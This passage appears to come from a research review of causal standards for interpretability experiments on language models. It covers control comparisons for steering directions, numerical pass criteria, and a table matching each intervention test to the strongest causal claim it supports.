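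Eftekharizadeh concentrates on controls, requiring every favourable result to have a comparison that keeps the procedure but removes the identity of the variable in question. A direction is compared with a vector from shuffled labels, and activations copied from another run are compared with those copied from a run with a different value of the variable. In the hint experiment, for example, activations from runs with different hints moved the explanation about equally far, so the effect depended little on which hint the run contained.

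The standard for directions has three numerical conditions. The effect must differ reliably from zero. The control's effect must be less than half as large, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. The control's effect must also be at most a tenth of the effect of changing the input. Researchers must also choose the layer before they see how well interventions work there, and report how much each edit changed the activations.

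The original refusal study would not meet this rule about layers, because it chose its vector by the effects of removing and adding it. Some of Gong and colleagues' results would probably fail the comparison with controls. On requests without an action or analysis verb, subtracting 1.5 times the vector stopped every call in Qwen3.5-9B, but subtracting a random vector of the same length stopped 73.8% of them. In Qwen3-8B, the random vector stopped only 16.2%.

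The limit of one half is somewhat arbitrary, and a good direction can fail the test if the shuffled vectors are too similar to the real one. Eftekharizadeh partly allows for this by taking a failure to mean only that the experiment has not established a causal claim. A direction must pass before such a claim can be made, but passing doesn't prove it.

Neither proposal provides a test for whether a cause is also a reason. To find out, a researcher has to trace the direction back to the request and instructions. The table gives the strongest claim each test supports, assuming suitable controls rule out general disturbance.

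| Test | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The direction predicts the action on new prompts | The activations carry information about the action |
| Adding the direction produces the action | The direction can be used to cause the action on prompts like these |
| Removing the direction makes the action less frequent | Some of these actions depend on the component |
| Removing it stops one action, with the prompt and sampling fixed | The component was a cause of that action, compared with the chosen replacement value |
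| Removing it stops one action only when backup signals stay at their original values | The component was a cause of that action, although a backup could have replaced it |
| Copying only the component from a contrasting request changes the action | The component carries at least part of the difference between the two requests that matters for the action |
| Tracing links the component to the request and instructions, and interventions confirm each link | Those parts of the prompt helped cause the action by way of the component, and are candidates for the reason |
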